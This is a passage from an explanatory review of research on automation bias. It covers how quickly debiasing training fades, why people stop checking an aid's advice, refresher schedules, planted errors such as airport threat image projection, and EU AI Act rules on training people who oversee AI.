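Neither experiment had an untrained group, and taking a test repeatedly can improve people's scores. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. They were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. The effect was smaller than the games' effect, but it suggests that some of the apparent retention comes from practice with the test. About a fifth of the participants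 in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues missed the final test.

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested the effects of debiasing training at least two weeks later or in a realistic new setting. They found only 12, and 11 of these tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases. The longest delay was 12 weeks. Automation bias was not among the 14 biases covered. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life, and call for studies lasting at least a year.

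Some of the effects in the review faded sooner than those of Morewedge's games. Lee and colleagues taught people about two biases with a slideshow, a game or both. After four weeks, the benefit had shrunk significantly for people who had only the slideshow or only the game, but not for people who had both. Aczel and colleagues taught people to recognise the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, the training had improved a combined score for four statistical biases but had no significant effect on any single bias.

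The games' effects are also unusually large. Swaryandini and colleagues pooled 41 of the trials in their review and found that debiasing courses reduced students' biases by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.39). This figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for the games, because Morewedge and colleagues compared the same people before and after training. When a course's initial effect is small, people can be left with very little protection even if most of the effect lasts.

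### A test that students didn't recognise

People may apply a lesson about bias only when they know they are being tested on it. Sellier and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the test in an ordinary business course at HEC Paris. All the students could play the first of Morewedge's games in a session of their choice, so some played before the class with the test and others were due to play after it. Different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

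In the test, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. Racing seemed profitable if the engine was unlikely to fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and looked inconclusive by itself. A second graph showed the races without failures. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold, but those who wanted to race could easily stop after the first graph.

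Of the 182 trained students, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 untrained ones. Training therefore prevented about 13 bad decisions for every hundred students, a relative fall of 19 per cent. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave this fall as 29 per cent, but the journal's current version says 19 per cent. Korteling and colleagues call the 19 per cent low, but they misread it as the share of students who transferred what they had learned.

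How long this benefit lasted is less clear. Of the students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups. But the second group had only 57 students, and it did not differ significantly from the untrained students either. The benefit at about seven weeks was 9 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 6 points worse to 24 points better.

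The published figures also offer weak evidence that much of the effect disappeared within days and the rest lasted. Only 48 per cent of the students who had trained in the three days before the test chose to race, which implies about 63 per cent for those who had trained four to eleven days before, the same as after seven weeks. With groups of 50 and 75 students, though, chance could explain the difference.

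The researchers did not assign students to sessions at random, and students who signed up early may have been more careful decision-makers. The trained group did score higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this score, grades and other differences, so self-selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the racing case for teaching rather than testing. They trained master's students and analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Both groups showed less confirmation bias after a 40-minute session. This is useful evidence that professionals can benefit, but the second test took place in the same session and there was no untrained group.

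### Sixteen months after a class

Bishop and colleagues studied a much longer course, a critical thinking class at an American university. It taught five rules, such as not treating a correlation as proof of a cause and not continuing with a plan just because of money already lost. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students would openly agree with it. For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases mixed in with other problems. If they broke a rule, the teacher reminded them that they had accepted it.

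On the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how strongly the facts supported the conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7. Lower ratings were better for the flawed arguments. The table compares students from the class with students from other philosophy classes, counting only those who also took the final test.

| Rule | Difference at the end of the class | Difference 16 months later |
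|---|---|---|
| A correlation doesn't prove a cause | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Ignore costs that you can't recover | 3.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Compare a choice with its alternatives | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |

The class had no significant effect on the fifth rule, about runs of luck, which most students already followed. For the other rules, the remaining differences were large, at about 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations. But retention ranged from less than 40 per cent to more than 80 per cent, even though students learned all the rules in the same class. The final test used new questions, which may account for some of the change.

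Only 28 of the 113 students from the class and 66 of the 284 other students took the final test. Students had also chosen their own classes, and each test had one question per rule. The invitation and the questions could easily have reminded students of what they had learned, because the invitation came from the research team, which included the class's teacher, and the questions had the same format as before.

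The tests also included two reasonable arguments. In the final test, students who had taken the class rated one of them 5.6 on average, while the other students rated it 6.3. The class may have made students slightly too critical. Training against automation bias carries the same risk, because it could teach people to reject an aid's correct advice.

This is encouraging evidence for months of practice, but we can infer little from it about a ten-minute briefing on automation bias. None of these students had to question a machine's advice while busy with something else.

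### Why people stop checking

An aid that is usually right gives people new reasons to trust it after a course ends. In the Berlin experiment, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but people kept checking nearly everything for the whole two-hour session. Over a longer period, recovered trust might still lead people to check less. The process-control experiment in which people adjusted to the automation's current reliability suggests that recent experience can outweigh training.

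Checking also takes effort, and if an aid is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a person who checks every answer finds no error 49 times out of 50. Skipping checks can therefore become a habit, a process that Manzey and colleagues compare to what other researchers call "learned carelessness".

People may stop doing the most laborious parts of a check first. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose aid carried out the repairs automatically were the most likely to skip the test interventions that some checks required. They still opened most of the readings, so counting only the readings would not have revealed the skipped interventions. These students were also the only group that never had to make such interventions during repairs.

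Employers can add to the pressure to skip checks. De Jong points out that checking and reflection take time, while many organisations adopt AI to handle more cases and judge staff by speed or output. An employee who skips checks to meet a target benefits immediately, but a customer or patient may suffer most of the harm from an error.

People can also forget how to check. In 2000, Sauer and colleagues reviewed research that found people keep continuous control skills, such as steering, for a long time but forget step-by-step procedures more easily. Checking a diagnosis is mostly a procedure, because people have to remember which readings to open for each fault and what each reading should show.

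Sauer and colleagues' own experiment was more reassuring. They trained 25 people on CAMS, the forerunner of the Berlin simulation, teaching some of them fixed procedures for dealing with faults and others how the parts of the system interact. Seventeen came back eight months later without having practised. Their performance had not declined overall, although the researchers had expected it to. During complex faults, however, they concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others. If that happened at work, people might neglect to monitor for problems that an aid had missed.

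The experiment suggests that people with extensive training can still control a complicated system months later. It doesn't show that they would use that ability to question an aid, because the simulation gave them no diagnosis to accept. Eight of the original participants didn't return, and those who did may have been the more capable ones.

Finally, the workplace lacks the cues that a course provides. People taking a course on automation bias expect the aid to be wrong, but at work they are thinking about the patient, the flight or the report. Sellier and colleagues describe earlier debiasing research in which training often failed to carry over to new problems unless it was extensive or people knew they were being tested. In their own disguised test, some of the benefit survived without a reminder, at least for a few days.

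On-screen reminders can replace some of the missing cues, but their effect may fade too. De Jong argues that people who see the same prompt repeatedly can learn to answer it without thinking, just as they dismiss familiar security warnings. People may also learn to reflect only when the prompt appears, and stop reflecting when their employer changes the software. This concern is plausible, but de Jong presents it as an open question, not a finding about AI users.

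Korteling and colleagues offer a more pessimistic explanation for why debiasing doesn't carry over well. They argue that biases come from how the brain processes information and from human evolution, so training may teach people a rule or "trick" for one kind of task without changing the underlying tendency. Even if they are right, the trick can be useful when the task is narrow. An operator who always opens the flow meter before approving a repair avoids some wrong diagnoses. But the operator has to remember the rule and recognise when it applies.

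These causes need different tests. If people have forgotten the procedure, they will fail even when someone asks them to check. If they check correctly when asked but not otherwise, the problem is more likely to be effort, trust or missing cues. Researchers could test whether correct outputs cause the fading by training two groups, letting only one use a reliable aid for a month, and then testing both. If the group that used the aid checked less, the aid's successes would be a more likely explanation than the passage of time. No published experiment on automation bias appears to have made this comparison.

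### When it makes sense to check less

Someone who checks less after months of correct advice may be responding sensibly to the evidence. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile can show how much evidence would justify checking less. If a check always exposes a wrong answer, and an undetected error is 20 times as bad as the effort of checking, then checking is worthwhile on average when the aid is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

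Now suppose that a trainee sees the aid fail twice in ten cases. Before the exercise, the trainee knew nothing about the aid and considered every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After f failures in n cases, it gives an expected failure rate of

(f + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For two failures in ten cases, that is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent, so the trainee should check. If the next m cases are all correct, the estimate falls to

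3 ÷ (12 + m)

After 48 correct cases, it is exactly 5 per cent. The forty-ninth brings it down to 3 ÷ 61, or about 4.9 per cent, and a check is no longer expected to be worthwhile.

The number of correct cases needed depends heavily on the cost of an error.

| Cost of an undetected error, compared with a check | Checking pays above a failure rate of | Correct cases after which it no longer pays |
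|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 4 |
| 20 times | 5% | 49 |
| 100 times | 1% | 289 |

A person who handles ten cases each working day would reach 49 in a week and 289 in about six weeks. The caution people learn from a course could therefore fade for good reason within a period that most experiments don't test. The first row also shows how an employee and an employer can disagree about when to stop checking. If an error is only five times as bad as a check for the employee but 100 times as bad for the organisation, the employee has reason to stop after four correct cases, long before the organisation would want them to.

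The calculation assumes that the failures in the exercise are a fair sample of the aid's work. If the instructor planted them and the real failure rate is 1 per cent, the trainee should start by expecting that rate, not 25 per cent. With an error 20 times as bad as having to make a check, checking everything would then waste effort from the first day, so continued checking does not always show that the course succeeded.

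The 49 cases also have to be correct, not just appear so. If a radiologist never learns that some of the suggestions she accepted were wrong, she will count them as successes, and her estimate of the failure rate will keep falling however bad the software is. The estimate also becomes harder to correct as she checks less.

Clustered errors are another danger. Suppose an aid is wrong in 1 per cent of all cases, but all its errors concern one rare condition that makes up 2 per cent of cases. The aid is then wrong for half the patients with that condition. A doctor who looks only at the overall error rate would stop checking, although checking is still well worthwhile for those patients. There is also about a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 49 patients has the condition, so a doctor may see a long run of correct answers without learning how the aid performs on it. The sensible response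 is to check less in general but keep checking suspected cases of that condition.

Some errors also do far more harm than others. A record of 49 correct cases may be enough to trust software with reminders about routine appointments. If the same software also recommends drug doses, the harm from a wrong dose could outweigh the effort of a check thousands of times over, so the same record wouldn't justify trusting the dose unchecked.

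An update to the aid can make its old record misleading. Suppose the trainee from the example has seen 500 correct cases since the course and now estimates a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. A new version of the aid is then wrong one time in five. If the trainee gives every case equal weight, the estimate will rise above 5 per cent again only after about 150 more cases, 30 of them wrong. Real people may react faster, since a single failure sharply lowered trust in the Berlin experiment, but only if they notice the errors. A trainee who knew about the update and discarded the old record would again expect a failure rate of 50 per cent and would check the next case.

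## Refresher training and planted errors on the job

An organisation can try to make the effect of training last by repeating the training, or by planting known errors in people's ordinary work and telling them whether they caught each one. No published experiment appears to have compared refresher intervals for automation bias. The evidence comes from studies of other skills, mainly recognising fraudulent emails and searching X-ray images.

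### How often to repeat the training

Many employers run a yearly course on avoiding phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people did better on security quizzes right after training, but four or five months later did no better than they had before it. In one study, by Zhang and colleagues, the gain was gone after a month.

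That would make a yearly refresher far too infrequent. In their own data from UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the annual course and whether they clicked on simulated phishing emails. The course may have had an effect that faded quickly, or no effect at all, in which case repeating it more often wouldn't help.

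Over eight months, the hospital sent simulated phishing emails as planted errors to more than 19,500 employees. Each employee was randomly assigned to see either one of four kinds of lesson or just an error page whenever they clicked. The lessons lowered the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. In a typical exercise, about one employee in ten clicked and so saw a lesson, and more than half of the visits to the lesson pages ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click the next time, though they may already have been more careful.

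An employer can make the lesson mandatory, as the company in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) did through its HR system. But the content may matter less than the reminder. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and others in which employees who got training did no better than those who got only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again.

Phishing and automation bias both require people to become suspicious while they are busy with something else, but people facing phishing aren't relying on an aid that is usually right. A first refresher after one to three months is a reasonable guess for a course on automation bias, but an organisation would do better to measure how many errors its staff catch and repeat the training when that number drops.

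### Threat image projection

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports measure how well they detect threats with threat image projection (TIP), which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

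Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that planted images usually appear in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears when a screener misses a planted image.

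Buser and colleagues compared screeners' performance on planted images with their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The data covered 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners caught the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted images are therefore some indication of real detection, although screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items.

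The study can't show that TIP makes screeners better, because all of them worked with it. Their scores on planted images rose over the four years, but they may just have learned to recognise the images. Trials that randomly assign some working screeners to work without TIP are hard to find.

### What happens when targets become more common

Laboratory experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In one simulated baggage task, people missed targets four times as often when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when half did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The 1.8 figure may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report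 larger shifts.

If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report targets, planting more targets should lead them to report more of everything, including false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2 per cent of which contained targets. Between these, they searched ten bursts of 40 bags, half with targets, and received feedback only on the bursts. They then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling bags with targets from bags without.

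Bursts of frequent targets worked better for professionals, improving discrimination as well as willingness to report among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the benefit for screeners carried over when threats became rare again. Chen and Howe warn that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases. At that rate, someone who handles 50 cases a day would need one every morning.

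Chen and Howe tried planting targets continuously in a simulation of breast screening. They compared this with double reading, the usual practice in Australia, where two people read every image. With planting, only one person read each image, and the share of images with a target rose from 4 to 44 per cent. When the targets had realistic shapes, people found more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent, and people were no better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The readers were mostly students, and since the two procedures also differed in the number of readers, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

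### Planted errors in AI-assisted work

A person who reviews the output of a good AI is also looking for rare errors, so checking can become more burdensome as accuracy improves, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and treating each miss as evidence that the user's judgement has slipped. It also recommends that users regularly do the task without AI. Trials of planted errors in ordinary AI-assisted work are hard to find.

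In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right. A test with planted errors should therefore count an error as caught only if the reviewer's final decision is right.

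The other, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), concerns people supervising AI agents. After an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but the numbers are small and *Looks Fine to Me* calls the evidence suggestive. This result contrasts with the Berlin simulation, where one early failure kept people checking for two hours. If caution can fade after a single correct task, planting one error a day won't keep people alert through recency alone.

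### Choosing what to plant

The pooled search experiments also suggest that planting errors at a low rate has little direct effect. Each percentage-point increase in how common targets were went with a shift of 0.054 standard deviations in people's willingness to report one. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and its owner plants errors in another 2 per cent, that figure implies reviewers would become more willing to object by only about 0.1 standard deviations. This is a rough extrapolation, as few of the experiments used rates below 1 per cent. Planting errors at such rates may be more useful for measuring vigilance than for raising it, unless knowing about the test makes people more careful. A short daily exercise with many errors may improve detection more.

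Planted errors should resemble the real errors that matter most. According to Chen and Howe, experiments by Wolfe's group found that frequently showing people one tool helped them find a rarer tool, but putting a water bottle in 44 per cent of the bags did not help them find a rare gun. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, however, credits only the bursts with improving detection. The benefit of practice can be even narrower. The Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which 16 young adults got better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage, but not when the size of the knives changed.

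Planted errors should include both false marks and missing ones, in varied sizes and positions, as in the mammography practice described earlier. An organisation can also keep some kinds of error out of the routine programme and use them in occasional separate tests, as airports do with covert tests, to check whether reviewers have learned to spot only the kinds in the routine programme.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise signs that an error was planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 planted images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. Without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7, a small difference. Planted errors in text could have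 similar giveaways, such as a change of style in the altered sentence.

Inventing a whole case is safer than adding an error to a real one, because nobody receives the wrong treatment if the system fails to reveal the error. A hospital could use old scans with a known outcome. If it alters the advice on a current patient, it has to hold the doctor's decision, restore the original advice and have the doctor review the case again. Invented cases with correct advice also let the organisation measure how often people reject good advice, which the system at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues couldn't do.

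Staff can know about the programme without knowing which cases are planted. The airport's screeners knew, and so did Chen and Howe's readers, who still found more targets. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that no target was present. It makes more sense to give feedback only on planted errors and any real errors that come to light. Buser and colleagues add that screeners may wrongly relax once the system shows that a suspicious bag contains no planted image. A reviewer who suspects an error should therefore finish checking it before learning whether it was a test.

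### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and 2 per cent of them are planted errors, which makes one a day. To estimate a catch rate of about 80 per cent to within 15 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the organisation needs

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 27.3

or 28 planted errors, and so 28 working days. The table compares this with stricter aims. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them, and the last two rows use averages from the airport.

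| Aim | Planted errors per reviewer | Working days at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 15 points | 28 | 28 |
| Catch rate to within 10 points | 62 | 62 |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | 246 | 246 |
| Comparing reviewers, reliability of 0.7 | 125 | 125 |
| Comparing reviewers, reliability of 0.8 | 214 | 214 |

Buser and colleagues recommend that a score reach a reliability of at least 0.8 before it has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. At one planted error a day, reaching that level takes most of a year.

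It also takes a long time to detect from one person's results that the effect of training has faded. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent requires 79 planted errors before the fall and 79 after it. A team of eight would get through each set in ten working days. It is therefore more practical to time refreshers by the team's results and use individual results as private feedback.

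### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets a general training duty. It originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and how they will use the system, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons for the change are that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened small firms.

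Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed their application to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

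None of these articles sets a refresher interval or requires an organisation to show that the effect of training has lasted. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for Article 14 with questions about how an organisation trains its overseers and what it does to reduce overreliance, but answering them is voluntary. In airport screening, by contrast, the EU requires additional training for any screener whose score on planted images falls below a set threshold, according to Buser and colleagues.
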